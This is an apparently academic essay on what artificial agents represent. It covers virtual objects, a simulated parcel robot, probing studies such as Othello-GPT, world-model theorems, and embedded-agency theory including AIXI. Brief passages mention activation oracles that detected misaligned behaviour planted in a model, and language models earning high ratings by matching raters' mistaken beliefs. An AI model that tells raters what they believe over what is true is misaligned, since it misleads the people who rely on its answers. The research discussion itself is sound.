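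The 2018 paper, translated into French by Alexandre Declos and Vincent Granata as *Le virtuel et le réel*, gives two main arguments that virtual objects are digital objects. First, virtual objects affect one another and users, and digital objects are what really have these effects. Second, we perceive virtual objects when we use virtual reality, and digital objects cause those perceptions. We can't be perceiving images on a screen, because several people with separate screens can see the same virtual object.

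Chalmers calls a virtual rose virtually red, rather than red in the ordinary sense, because it normally produces experiences of red through a headset. That definition doesn't help with a robot that has no experiences, but he also suggests defining virtual space by how digital objects interact. Two objects are close together if they can readily affect each other, wherever they are on the chip. So two cells of a simulated corridor can be neighbours because a single "move right" takes the robot from the first to the second.

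### Are virtual objects fictions?

Virtual fictionalists think that a virtual dragon exists only in a fiction, like Tolkien's wizard Gandalf. On their view, a state that seems to be about a virtual tree refers to nothing real, though the fiction may contain a tree. They can answer Chalmers's argument about causes by saying that virtual objects have causal powers only in the sense that Gandalf does, and that any real effects come from the computer's representations of them. Chalmers accepts that neither of his arguments is decisive.

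Beisbart (2019), in *Virtual Realism*, imagines a ten-year-old, Tina, who asks for a cat and receives a headset that shows one. Her father helps scientists run simulations, and Tina points out that if her virtual cat is a real object, he must work with real virtual galaxies every day. Beisbart thinks that treating virtual things as real objects in this way would imply an unreasonable number of digital objects. In his view, the computer produces descriptions of a fictional model, and the cat and the galaxies are parts of that model. Chalmers replied to him and other critics in *The Virtual as the Digital* (2020), where he explains more fully what he means by data structures and digital objects.

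This seems a good account of what the scientists are doing. When they print out a galaxy's mass, they have a description and can ask whether any real galaxy fits it. The account is less convincing for an agent that lives in a simulation. Suppose a simulator stores the corridor robot's position as a number from 0 to 3, and sends the robot's controller a report that depends on this number. The controller's register can fail to match the stored number, but the stored number can't be wrong, because there is nothing further for it to match. For the controller, the number is part of its world, not a description of it. A visitor to a virtual world can pretend, as a reader of Tolkien does, but the controller isn't pretending.

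Even so, the simulated corridor may not contain any cells. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, argues that virtual things always implement only some features of what they are modelled on. If the simulator stores only the robot's position, the value 11 can be about that position being 3, but no digital object is the right-hand cell. The case for real virtual cells is stronger if the simulator keeps a record of each cell's wall colour and contents. We would therefore need to read the simulator's code to find out whether the robot's world contains cells.

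Knowles, in *The Social Reality of Virtual Worlds*, takes a third view, that virtual objects are social objects that depend on a computer's states but also on social and other factors outside it. This works well for a coin in a shared game, which has value only because players accept it, but is less helpful for a robot alone in a corridor.

### A storm that makes nothing wet

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs", Searle points out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to drench us. He thinks it is just as mistaken to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

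The comparison doesn't work for everything a computer simulates. Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, accepts it for storms and for flight simulators, which carry no passengers, but points out that a computer doing multiplication really calculates. Chalmers similarly says that a virtual library is a library, but a virtual kitten is not a kitten. So Searle has to show that minds are more like rain than like multiplication. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, agree with him about consciousness, which they think only living things have.

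There is no water in the computer, so if a simulated agent has never encountered water, its state for rain can't be tracking water. Chalmers agrees. But the state could still be about the simulated storm. In a detailed enough simulation, the storm changes the stored wetness of the ground, which makes the agent's simulated wheels slip. An agent that represents the storm can slow down before they slip.

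On most theories of content, a simulated agent can refer, rather than only simulate referring. These theories require some combination of causes, correlations and a history of selection, and the computer can supply all of these. For example, when the simulator ignores a "move right" command to imitate a slipping wheel, its position number really does differ from the one in the controller's register. If the controller then drops a simulated parcel too early, the count of successful deliveries is lower than it would have been.

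Searle would reject this, because he argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* that only states that are at least potentially conscious can be about anything in their own right. If he is right, the simulated robot's states have no content of their own, but neither do those of a metal robot in a real corridor, so his objection applies to unconscious machines in general, whether or not they are simulated.

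### From software to a real corridor

Suppose the parcel robot's controller spends a year connected to a simulator. The simulator stores the robot's position, occasionally fails to carry out a command, and counts a delivery whenever the controller drops a parcel in the right place. A learning process keeps the driving routine because its delivery count is high. The engineers then delete the simulated corridor and connect the controller to a metal robot, leaving the code and the register unchanged. The register still holds 11 because the simulated robot was at the right-hand end, but the metal robot is in the third cell.

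Its next parcel is for the right-hand cell, and the robot drops it one cell short. Whether the register was wrong depends on what 11 is about:

| Account | What 11 is about in the simulation | What 11 is about just after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | Whatever in the simulation causes 11 | Whatever in the corridor causes 11 |
| Dretske, strict information | The commands and reports that lead the program to 11 | The same |
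| Dretske, open-ended learning | No answer, because this controller can't learn new cues | The same |
| Fodor | The report "right end", or nothing if counting is a separate route to 11 | The same |
| Millikan | The right-hand end of the simulated corridor | Still the simulated end, until real deliveries help to preserve the routine |
| Neander (for the sensor's report only) | The end of the simulated corridor | Something green ahead, because the metal robot's sensor has its own history |
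| Shared structure alone | The last member of any set of four things | The same |
| Exploited structure | The last of four places in the simulated row | The last of four places in a row, but the real row only if present causes settle which row it is |
| Shea | The simulated position, which explains the counted deliveries | The real position if the makers designed the controller for real deliveries, and otherwise the simulated one for a time |
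| Egan | The simulated cell, when we explain the count | The real cell, when we explain the misplaced parcel |

On Fodor's theory, 11 has the same content in both corridors, because the simulated wall and the real one each produce it by way of the report "right end". That content is the report, for the same reason that it was green light in the case of the coat, so the theory gives us no way to distinguish one corridor from the other.

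Millikan's theory does distinguish them, but with an odd result. If 11 still means the simulated end, the register was wrong when the robot dropped its parcel short, but it would also have been wrong if the metal robot had been standing in the right-hand cell and the parcel had arrived safely. Chalmers's gambler would similarly be wrong about being in Las Vegas however much he won. This is more plausible for him because he has a lifetime of beliefs about a particular city, whereas the controller has no states that record which corridor it learned in.

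A better description of the content may be "the right-hand end of the row I am moving along". This description fits every success in the simulation and would also fit a success in the real corridor. Like the word "here", 11 would keep its meaning when the robot moved, but pick out a different place. The register would have been correct before the change, and wrong afterwards only because the metal robot was standing in the third cell. Millikan's theory doesn't clearly favour this description over the narrower one, for much the same reason that it is hard to say whether a frog's state is about flies or food.

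The makers' intentions might also matter. If they wrote the controller for a particular hospital corridor, they could say that 11 referred to that corridor all along, and that the simulation was only a rehearsal. Similarly, an altimeter in a flight simulator displays a height even though the trainee is sitting on the ground.

This is harder to extend to the tree. A state that an agent learned entirely from virtual trees doesn't mean "whatever is here", and a real tree has roots and sap that the simulator may have left out. On Chalmers's account, the state is about virtual trees, so if it responds to an oak on the agent's first day outside, the agent has mistaken the oak for something else. The engineers would call the response a success, because they trained the agent to find real trees. I think both descriptions are defensible, but the training counts as preparation for the outside world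 only on the engineers' description.

### Could the agent learn about the outer machine?

The controller receives only three kinds of report from its simulator. If two different computers run the simulator correctly, with the same starting state and the same simulated slips, they will send it the same reports in the same order, so it could not work out from them which computer it was connected to. Even a much cleverer agent with much richer input could not discover any fact about the hardware that made no difference to its input. In *Kant Meets Cyberpunk*, Eric Schwitzgebel uses life in a virtual world to show how science might be unable to discover the fundamental nature of things. Chalmers makes a related comparison with Kant and Russell, because people in a simulation could learn how things affect one another without learning what they are like in themselves.

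But simulations are often imperfect. Chalmers mentions the film *The Thirteenth Floor*, whose simulation covers only California. Anyone who tries to drive to Nevada finds the road closed for repair. An agent might also notice the effects of how the computer stores numbers. Suppose the corridor is very long, and the simulator stores positions in the common 32-bit floating-point format. This format can store 16,777,216 (2^24) and 16,777,218, but not 16,777,217. When the robot is at 16,777,216 and tries to move one cell right, the computer adds 1 and rounds the result back to 16,777,216, so the robot stays where it is. This looks like a wall, but a robot that could move two cells at once would get past it.

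An agent that knew about computers might take this as evidence that it was in a simulation, but another could treat it as a law of nature in its world. The observation alone wouldn't settle which was right. To support the first view, an agent would need to find several such oddities that a hypothesis about number formats explained better than a list of strange laws did.

The agent could also look for its own mind. Chalmers discusses simulated creatures whose mental processes run on different rules from the physics of their environment. If they became scientists, they would never find the basis of their thinking in the world they perceive, and would correctly conclude that it lay outside. The corridor robot is in the same position if its controller runs on a separate computer. It would not find the register however thoroughly it took apart its simulated body.

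The operators could tell the agent about the outer machine by typing messages into its input. If an operator who had seen the machine's cooling fans described them to an agent that could understand the description, the agent's words for the fans would be causally connected to them through that operator. This can't happen in Putnam's story because nobody is outside the vat.

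## Do trained models represent the world or only their data?

The corridor robot's register was easy to find because its makers put it there, but nobody writes the internal states of a neural network. A network passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic, and training improves the outputs by adjusting the weights, which are the numbers that control the arithmetic. For each input, the layers produce temporary numbers called activations. If a trained network has anything like a register, it is a pattern in these activations, and investigators have to find the pattern before they can ask what it is about.

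A language model is a network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in text that people wrote. A model that has received only text is in much the same position as a simulated agent that has learned about the computer's cooling fans from an operator's messages. The model's states may represent the things people wrote about, or only patterns in the writing.

### Probes and interventions

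Suppose a network has learned to continue transcripts of the corridor robot's commands and sensor reports. An investigator runs the network on thousands of transcripts, records the activations after each step, and labels each record with the cell the robot was in. The investigator then trains a small separate program, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations, and tests the probe on new transcripts. If the probe is usually right, the activations carry information about the robot's position.

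A successful probe shows that a network's activations correlate with the position, but not that the network uses the information the probe finds. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the activations might only preserve the list of past moves, while the probe learns the rules and computes the position from that list. Or the network might store the position in one pattern of activations while the probe reads another that doesn't affect the output.

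An intervention tests whether the network uses the information that the probe detects. The investigator replaces the activation pattern that the probe classifies as "second cell" with the one it classifies as "third cell", then lets the network continue. After another "move right", the network should predict the report "right end" instead of "neither". If it does, the pattern affects the output as a record of position would.

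### Othello-GPT

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues applied both methods to the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. They trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. Probes then predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to match a different board, the predicted moves changed accordingly, even when no legal game could have led to that board.

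The Othello network had not simply memorised games. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. Goldstein and Levinstein report that when the researchers left all games starting with one of these moves out of the training data, the network did equally well on them. Goldstein and Levinstein also describe a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. At first it answered the sums it had trained on perfectly and new ones poorly. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it could also do the new sums, by placing the numbers on a circle and adding them there.

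However, the Othello probes could only classify squares as "black", "white" or "empty", because the researchers had chosen those categories. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that Nanda and colleagues got different results when they instead described the board according to whose turn it was. Smith's inscription error can enter an experiment through such a choice of categories. A network that divides the discs into the current player's and the opponent's has a different ontology from one that divides them into black and white, though the two divisions coincide on any single turn.

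Intervening on one turn can't distinguish a code for "black" from a code for "belongs to the player to move" either, since turning a black disc white also gives it to the other player. Investigators would have to compare turns, because only the second code should change when the turn passes.

### Places, dates and hidden states

In "Language Models Represent Space and Time", first circulated in 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested whether Llama-2, a family of language models trained on text, represents where places are and when events happened. They used linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the models' activations, so it is harder to object that the probes, rather than the models, computed the answers. When the models read the name of a city or landmark, the probes could estimate its location. They could also estimate the dates of events. The results held across different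 prompts, and some individual neurons tracked a coordinate.

These were only probes, but Chen and colleagues later intervened on two other language models, as *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025) describes. Pushing the activations for a city away from its true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, while pushing them towards the true coordinates helped only slightly. So the pattern affects the answers, but it may still be a pattern about words, because the names of neighbouring cities also tend to occur in the same texts.

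The hidden states of a process are a cleaner case, because an experimenter can control them. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels slip one time in ten. It starts at the left end, and after one "move right" its sensor reports "neither", so it must be in the second cell. After another "move right" and another "neither", there is a 90% probability that it is in the third cell and a 10% probability that it is still in the second. After a third "move right" and a third "neither", the probability of the third cell rises to about 95%, because the robot could have slipped there or just arrived from the second cell. A good predictor of the sensor's reports has to keep track of these probabilities.

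In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained networks on data from processes with hidden states and found that the networks' activations represented the probabilities of those states geometrically. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the activations also encoded information about later outputs that wasn't needed to predict the next one. This is good evidence that training on data can produce a model of what generates the data, at least when the generator is small and the network has to predict only its outputs.

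### Reading activity without a fixed list

Some newer methods don't require investigators to choose the categories in advance. A sparse autoencoder, trained without labels, splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. An activation oracle, which Karvonen and colleagues described in 2026, is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Oracles have detected misaligned behaviour that later training had introduced into a model.

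Goldstein and Levinstein think that autoencoders and oracles both help to answer the worry that a probe may find patterns the model doesn't use. This is more convincing for autoencoders. An oracle answers in English, so if a model has a category that English has no word for, the oracle may give the nearest English word. Readers could easily take that as evidence that the model shares their categories.

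In 2025, other researchers traced how one feature led to another as Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular outputs. When the model wrote verse, features for possible rhyming words became active before it began the line. Some features responded to the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate circuits for each language handled only the last step. A feature that responds in all three languages can't be tied to one word, though it might still be tied to a pattern of use shared by the words for that concept.

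### Orbits without Newton

A network can predict very accurately without having the model its makers hoped for. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Given the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, the network had to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of the variation they accounted for) above 0.9999.

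Kepler could also predict orbits, but Newton explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further on new examples to output this force, but its predictions were poor. They then searched for formulas that fitted its outputs on five samples of solar systems, and found a different formula for each. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

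The comparison is slightly unfair, because the comparison model is given the planet's mass while the network has to learn it from the positions. The positions contain little information about it, since a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass. But this doesn't explain the missing distances, which anyone can calculate from the positions.

The experiment tests whether the network divides the world up as Newton did, and the network clearly doesn't. But this doesn't show that it represents only its data. Kepler's ellipses were about planets, although Kepler didn't have Newton's law.

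Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on a corridor of five cells. The networks learned from sequences of left moves, right moves and pauses that never went past either end. The researchers then assigned each cell a 0 or a 1 at random, fine-tuned each network on a few sequences labelled with their final cell's 0 or 1, and checked how it labelled other sequences. They repeated this with many random assignments. A network that generalises by position should always give the same label to two sequences that end in the same cell, and should often give different labels to two that end in different cells.

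The transformer's most probable next move was always legal, but it scored 0.48 for agreement within a cell and 0.68 for difference between cells, where 1 is perfect. An LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a running state from one step to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

The networks tended to err by treating positions alike if the same moves were legal in them. In the corridor, both moves are legal in all three middle cells, so this tendency produces three categories: the left end, the right end and everything in between. The corridor robot's sensor reports the same three categories. In Othello, a network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right.

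A network that always makes legal moves must still distinguish the second cell from the third, because moving left twice is legal from the third but not from the second. It must keep either the position or enough of the past moves to work it out. So the position could be recoverable from the activations, as the board was in Othello-GPT, even if the network doesn't rely on it when learning something new. Li's results are compatible with Vafa's because Li's probes measure what can be recovered, while Vafa's test measures what the network relies on in new learning. A 2024 study found that Othello-GPT's legal moves depend partly on a collection of rules of thumb alongside its model of the board.

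### A theorem about capable agents

These networks had only one task, whereas *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can achieve many different goals. It proves that anyone who can question such an agent can recover a model of its environment from its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions.

The proof assumes a finite set of states that the agent can observe directly. Each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent itself never chooses at random. It accepts goals made up of as many as n subgoals in order, such as reaching the third cell and then returning to the left end, and also choices between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that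 an action leads from one state to another, the recovered estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose "move right" works nine times in ten, and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. The estimate is within about 0.045 of the true 0.9 if the agent can handle goals with 101 subgoals, and within about 0.014 if it can handle goals with 1,001.

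The proof uses the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose a robot in a corridor can see which cell it is in. We ask it either to begin with "move left" and then succeed at most k times in its next 20 attempts to move right from the second cell, or to begin with "move right" and then succeed more than k times. The chance of more than 17 successes is 68%, and the chance of more than 18 is 39%. A robot that always chooses the more likely goal therefore begins with "move right" when k is 17 and with "move left" when k is 18. Someone who sees only its first commands can infer that the success rate is about 18 in 20.

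A probe is a second trained program, so the model might be in the probe rather than in the agent. This method avoids that problem because it doesn't require training a second program. But it shows only that the policy encodes the model. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses it, for instance to plan.

The theorem also doesn't cover narrow agents. The parcel robot moves right while its register is below the target, whether its wheels slip one time in ten or one time in three, so you can't tell from its behaviour how often they slip. Richens and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that are only good at goals they must reach with their next action. Since Vafa's networks learned only to predict the next step, their poor models don't contradict the theorem.

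Its assumptions are strict, but the method seems to tolerate some departures from them. In a test with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model was low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the proof to agents that choose at random and to environments the agent can only partly observe, such as the corridor robot's.

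The original theorem does not explain where an agent's ontology comes from, because it fixes the set of states in advance, assumes the agent can observe them, and expresses every goal in terms of them. If an agent already shares its investigators' states and is good enough at reaching them, it must also encode how those states follow one another. An agent left to itself might have divided the corridor differently.

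### Coconuts and capital cities

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It has never seen either island, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can take over one side of the conversation and answer a message about coconuts. Bender and Koller think it doesn't understand the message, and that language models don't understand text either.

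Goldstein and Levinstein reply that coconuts helped cause the messages, and that a clever enough octopus might form hypotheses about what caused them, as scientists do about things too small to see. They have no firm view on whether the octopus represents coconuts, but they think the evidence from inside language models strongly supports the view that these models represent the world.

The disagreement resembles the earlier one about whether the register's value 11 is about the right-hand cell or the sensor's report. For a language model, text takes the place of the sensor. Williams shows why a match between activations and the world doesn't settle the question. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models have similar activations for the names of similar colours, so the activations partly reflect how people see colours. But people also use the names of similar colours in similar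 ways, so the activations could reflect the statistics of the words and match the colours only because those statistics do.

Williams, building on Shea's account of exploited structure, therefore asks of any such match whether the processing responds to the relation between the activations, and whether the model succeeds because that relation matches one in the world. Some evidence suggests that processing does respond to such relations. In a study by Merullo and colleagues, adding a certain list of numbers to the activations for "Poland" led a model to answer "Warsaw". Adding the same list in other cases turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", but it had no effect in 37% of cases.

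Whether the model succeeds because of a match depends on what counts as success, and Williams derives that from the model's training. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, "Warsaw" would be a false answer to a question about Poland's capital but still the most likely next word. A model trained only to predict text would do its task correctly by predicting "Warsaw".

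The parcel robot succeeded by making deliveries in the corridor, but a text predictor succeeds only by predicting text. If its states correlate with the locations of cities, that helps only because people's writing correlates with those locations too. By the reasoning that made 11 about the cell, the model's states would then be about the writing. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), uses teleosemantics to argue for a similar conclusion, that the features of a model trained only on text prediction represent which words occur together.

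Goldstein and Levinstein have a good reply, which is that representing the world may be a means of predicting text. Suppose a writer mentions the drive between two small towns that no earlier text has mentioned together. A model could still estimate how long the writer will say the drive takes if it has worked out where each town is. Training would then have favoured states that track the towns' locations. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept this kind of argument more tentatively and find it most plausible in formal domains such as board games, where tracking the board helps to predict the next move. I think it is also plausible for geography, but much less so for matters on which people mostly repeat one another.

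### Facts or the beliefs of raters

After training a chatbot on text, companies usually train it further before releasing it. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its scores guide the chatbot's training. Williams thinks this changes the task, because an answer can now count against the model for being false as well as for being improbable. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this stage provides the clearest case of states that training has selected because they carry information about the world.

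But raters reward the answers they believe, so if most of them think Sydney is the capital of Australia, they will prefer "Sydney" to "Canberra". The ICML paper concludes that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu 2026) similarly argues that a language model is connected to the world only through its raters.

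An indirect connection to the world, through other people, may be enough for a model to represent it. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that people can think about quarks and ancient cities even though they have only heard about them from others. They admit that a language model's complete dependence on others is a substantial difference.

The ICML paper's objection is harder to answer. Suppose a learning process rewards the parcel robot whenever a supervisor watching a camera believes that a parcel has arrived. The register would still be about the corridor, because the robot can influence the supervisor's beliefs only by moving parcels through it. A language model can also get high ratings by matching its raters' beliefs directly, because it was trained on so much text that expresses what people believe. It may represent the world on some subjects and only people's beliefs on others.

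This objection doesn't apply to all current models. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe robots with models that learn from images, the robots' joint positions and records of their actions. Training keeps some of these models' states because they help produce a particular result in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that merely attaching a camera or an arm to a finished language model would not have the same effect, because it wouldn't change how the model's existing states arose.

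### Two other standards

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant asks what a language model represents, as philosophers of science ask of a map or an equation. Norms of use make a map of Lisbon represent Lisbon, so someone who uses it to find their way round Brussels is misusing it. Ruyant argues that language models represent a class of "appropriate" pieces of language that their makers have constructed. A chatbot's reply is usually an imaginary member of this class, so talking to one is a kind of fiction.

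This seems compatible with Williams's view, which concerns what the whole model represents for its users. A flight simulator's display may show the trainee a fictional height while a state inside the computer tracks a real stored number. Similarly, the conversation could be a fiction even if some of the model's activations track where Warsaw is.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, sets a stricter standard for the states themselves. Wu accepts that activations encode statistics and that some theories call this representation. But Wu is interested in states that a system uses according to what they are about, and whose errors count as failures within the system's own organisation, not only for an observer. The corridor robot partly meets the condition about errors, because its program replaces the register's value when it conflicts with a report of an end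 of the corridor.

Wu expects such a system to follow content rather than statistics when the two diverge, and cites studies in which language models did worse on logical problems after researchers changed the wording or removed familiar associations. Those studies, from 2023 and 2024, tested much weaker models than those of late 2026. Wu offers them as an illustration, not as proof that language models lack such states. Wu also appeals to Judea Pearl's result that observed correlations alone don't determine what causes what. That is less of an obstacle for a model trained on text than it may seem, because people write down the results of experiments as well as what they observe.

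Wu's main argument is that no current theory explains how a system first comes to have representations. According to teleosemantics, for example, selection fixes a state's content when a downstream part of the system uses the state to guide behaviour. Wu objects that this describes a system that already uses representations. But we can describe that downstream part without mentioning content. The parcel robot's driving routine compares two patterns of voltages and turns the wheels. A learning process could start with many such routines wired at random and keep one because its parcels arrived. Nothing would have to use the register as a representation before selection began, so Wu's regress doesn't seem to arise here.

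### Disputes an experiment could settle

Interventions can show whether a model uses a particular pattern. Williams proposes an extension that would help to determine whether the pattern represents the world or only the text, using cases where the two differ. For example, people may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with its capital, Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match the real capitals more closely, and separately to match the word pairings more closely, and see which change improves its performance more.

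The measure of performance has to suit the model's training. For a model trained only on text, the measure is how probable its continuations are, and for one trained on ratings, it is whether its answers are appropriate and true. Chen's intervention on city coordinates came close to this test, but it scored text predictors by whether they named the right country and didn't try any rival structure based on words.

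A similar experiment could test the claim about raters' beliefs, using questions on which most raters share a mistake that reliable texts in the training data correct. If the model gives the raters' answer, researchers could look for an internal state that still tracks the fact, and check whether the model's other answers depend on it. Finding such a state would be evidence against the claim that fine-tuning had redirected all the model's internal states towards raters' beliefs.

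When the raters are right, no experiment on the model can show whether its states are about the fact or about the raters' belief, because the same activations would have the same effects either way. The answer depends on which theory of content is true, as it did when Millikan and Neander disagreed about the frog. Such an experiment also could not show whether norms of use make a chatbot's replies fictional, since those norms belong to the people who build and use it.

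Even Williams's test compares only structures that somebody has thought of. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly alien, because models learn so differently from people. A state might track some combination of a city's size, wealth and fame that helps predict text but has no name. Making that state match the real capitals more closely might then improve performance more than making it match the word pairings more closely, even though the state represents neither.

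## What does a theory miss when it places the agent outside its world?

Researchers can test a network only for structures they have thought of. An ideal learner would not have this limit, because it could consider every world a program could compute, as Marcus Hutter's AIXI does. AIXI is also the best-known boxed agent, meaning that none of the worlds it considers contains AIXI itself.

### Every program is a hypothesis

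AIXI extends Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the problem that Solomonoff induction solves. On each turn, an agent receives one bit from an environment and must estimate the probability that the next bit is 1. The environment can be any Turing machine that writes bits on an output tape and never changes them. Every such machine is a hypothesis with a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program in bits. Longer programs get less weight because each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs.

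When a bit arrives, the agent discards every program that didn't output it. The prediction is then

P(next bit is 1) = (weight of the remaining programs that output 1 next) ÷ (weight of all the remaining programs).

Suppose only two programs remain, one of 20 bits that outputs 1 next and one of 25 bits that outputs 0. The shorter program has 2^5 = 32 times the weight of the other, so the probability of a 1 is 32/33, or about 97%. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the bits come from a computable probability distribution, the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

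Hutter added actions. In Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), an environment is a program p that a universal machine U runs on the agent's actions, and its output is the agent's percepts. Each percept e includes a reward r. The total weight of the programs that would answer the actions a₁ to aₘ with the percepts e₁ to eₘ is

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all p for which U(p, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ.

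On turn t, AIXI takes the action

aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ_{eₜ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

AIXI goes through every action it could take now, every percept that might follow, the best action after each of those percepts, and so on up to turn m. It adds up the rewards along each path, multiplies the sum by the weight of the programs that would produce that path, and then takes the current action with the highest total.

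Suppose AIXI controls the corridor robot, its wheels never slip, and only two programs fit its history so far. One program is 30 bits long and computes a corridor of four cells, and the other is 31 bits long and computes a corridor of five. (Real programs would be longer.) AIXI gives the four-cell corridor a probability of two thirds. If the robot then moves right three times from the left end, the first program outputs "right end" and the second "neither", so the next report eliminates one of them. Nobody had to tell AIXI how many cells to allow for. Its ontology, in the agent theorist's sense, includes anything a program can compute.

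The last turn, m, is chosen arbitrarily, and Soares shows how this can go wrong. Suppose AIXI always looks h steps ahead, and pressing a button loses it 1 point immediately, gains it 10 points h steps later, and loses it 100 points on the step after that. AIXI keeps pressing the button, losing a net 91 points each time, because the 100-point loss is always one step beyond its horizon. Soares considers this a quibble and thinks the serious problem is the separation between the agent and its environment.

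### Outside its own hypotheses

Calculating ξ exactly, as AIXI must, requires knowing which programs will eventually produce the right percepts. No computer can determine in general whether a program that has produced nothing so far ever will. A computer can approximate ξ from below by running all the programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that produces the right percepts. But it can't reliably choose the best action this way, because if we know only that one action is worth at least 5 and another at least 6, we don't know which is worth more.

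AIXI's choices are therefore harder to compute than any environment it considers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes that AIXI can't consider itself as part of its environment or consider an environment that contains another AIXI.

Placing the agent outside its world does no harm if the agent really is outside it, like Alexei, the video-game player in Demski and Garrabrant's example. The theory goes wrong when the world responds to something about the agent other than its actions.

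### The Heating Up game

Soares gives an example of this. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. The action P takes one prize. The action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but to work out X the agent has to reverse a hash, a function designed so that finding an input for a given output takes an enormous amount of computation. The box has a thermometer and destroys its prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The reward is 1 for P and 10 for X if the agent stays cool, and 0 for either if it overheats.

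Hutter's framework can't represent the Heating Up game. Each environment in the framework is a program that receives the agent's actions, and it receives the same X whether the agent found it by brute force or by a lucky guess, so no single program can give the first agent 0 and the second 10, as the game requires. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its total reward in every environment, with simpler environments counting for more. Their measure therefore can't include the game.

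A defender of AIXI could reply that an agent might play many rounds, find that X always brings 0, and settle for P. How hot a particular agent gets may depend only on its history, so some program could reproduce its rewards. But that program would give the wrong rewards for other agents. It would also represent X as worthless, although X is valuable and merely takes a lot of computation to work out. If the agent could avoid overheating by computing X more slowly or by a cleverer method, the program would not represent that possibility. As Soares points out, whether such a method exists depends on the agent's hardware, which a boxed model leaves out.

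### An inductor that rules itself out

The obvious response to uncomputability is to limit the hypotheses. Soares imagines a Solomonoff inductor that considers only programs shorter than l bits and allows each at most t steps per turn. Hutter's AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, has similar limits.

Suppose l is 20 and t is 1,000. There are about a million programs shorter than 20 bits, so the inductor may need a billion steps per turn to run them all. Any world that contains the inductor has to carry out those steps too, so it needs at least a billion steps per turn, a million times the 1,000-step limit. The inductor therefore gives its own world a probability of zero. No evidence can correct this, because updating multiplies a hypothesis's probability by some factor, and any multiple of zero is zero. Raising t doesn't help, because the inductor's own running time rises with it.

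The inductor might still predict its percepts well. If the robot's sensor reports depend only on its position, a short program that computes the corridor and leaves out the controller will predict them all correctly. Leaving out the agent matters when its computing affects what it perceives, as in the Heating Up game. Soares concludes that an agent inside its world has to reason about an environment it can't compute, and that nobody yet had a satisfactory theory of how to do this.

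### Predicting one's own actions

Perhaps the simplest way to put the agent back into its world is to have it predict its own actions as well as its percepts. People usually assumed this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found that nobody had analysed it in detail (*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). They call the resulting agent joint AIXI.

In joint AIXI, a hypothesis no longer receives the actions as input. It is a program that outputs the whole history, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on, as though the same laws produced both the agent's behaviour and the world's. The weight of a history x is

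ξ_U(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all p whose output begins with x.

To predict a percept e after a history h and an action a, the agent divides the weight of the history that includes the percept by the weight of the history without it:

P(e | ha) = ξ_U(hae) ÷ ξ_U(ha).

It then plans for the highest expected reward, as AIXI does.

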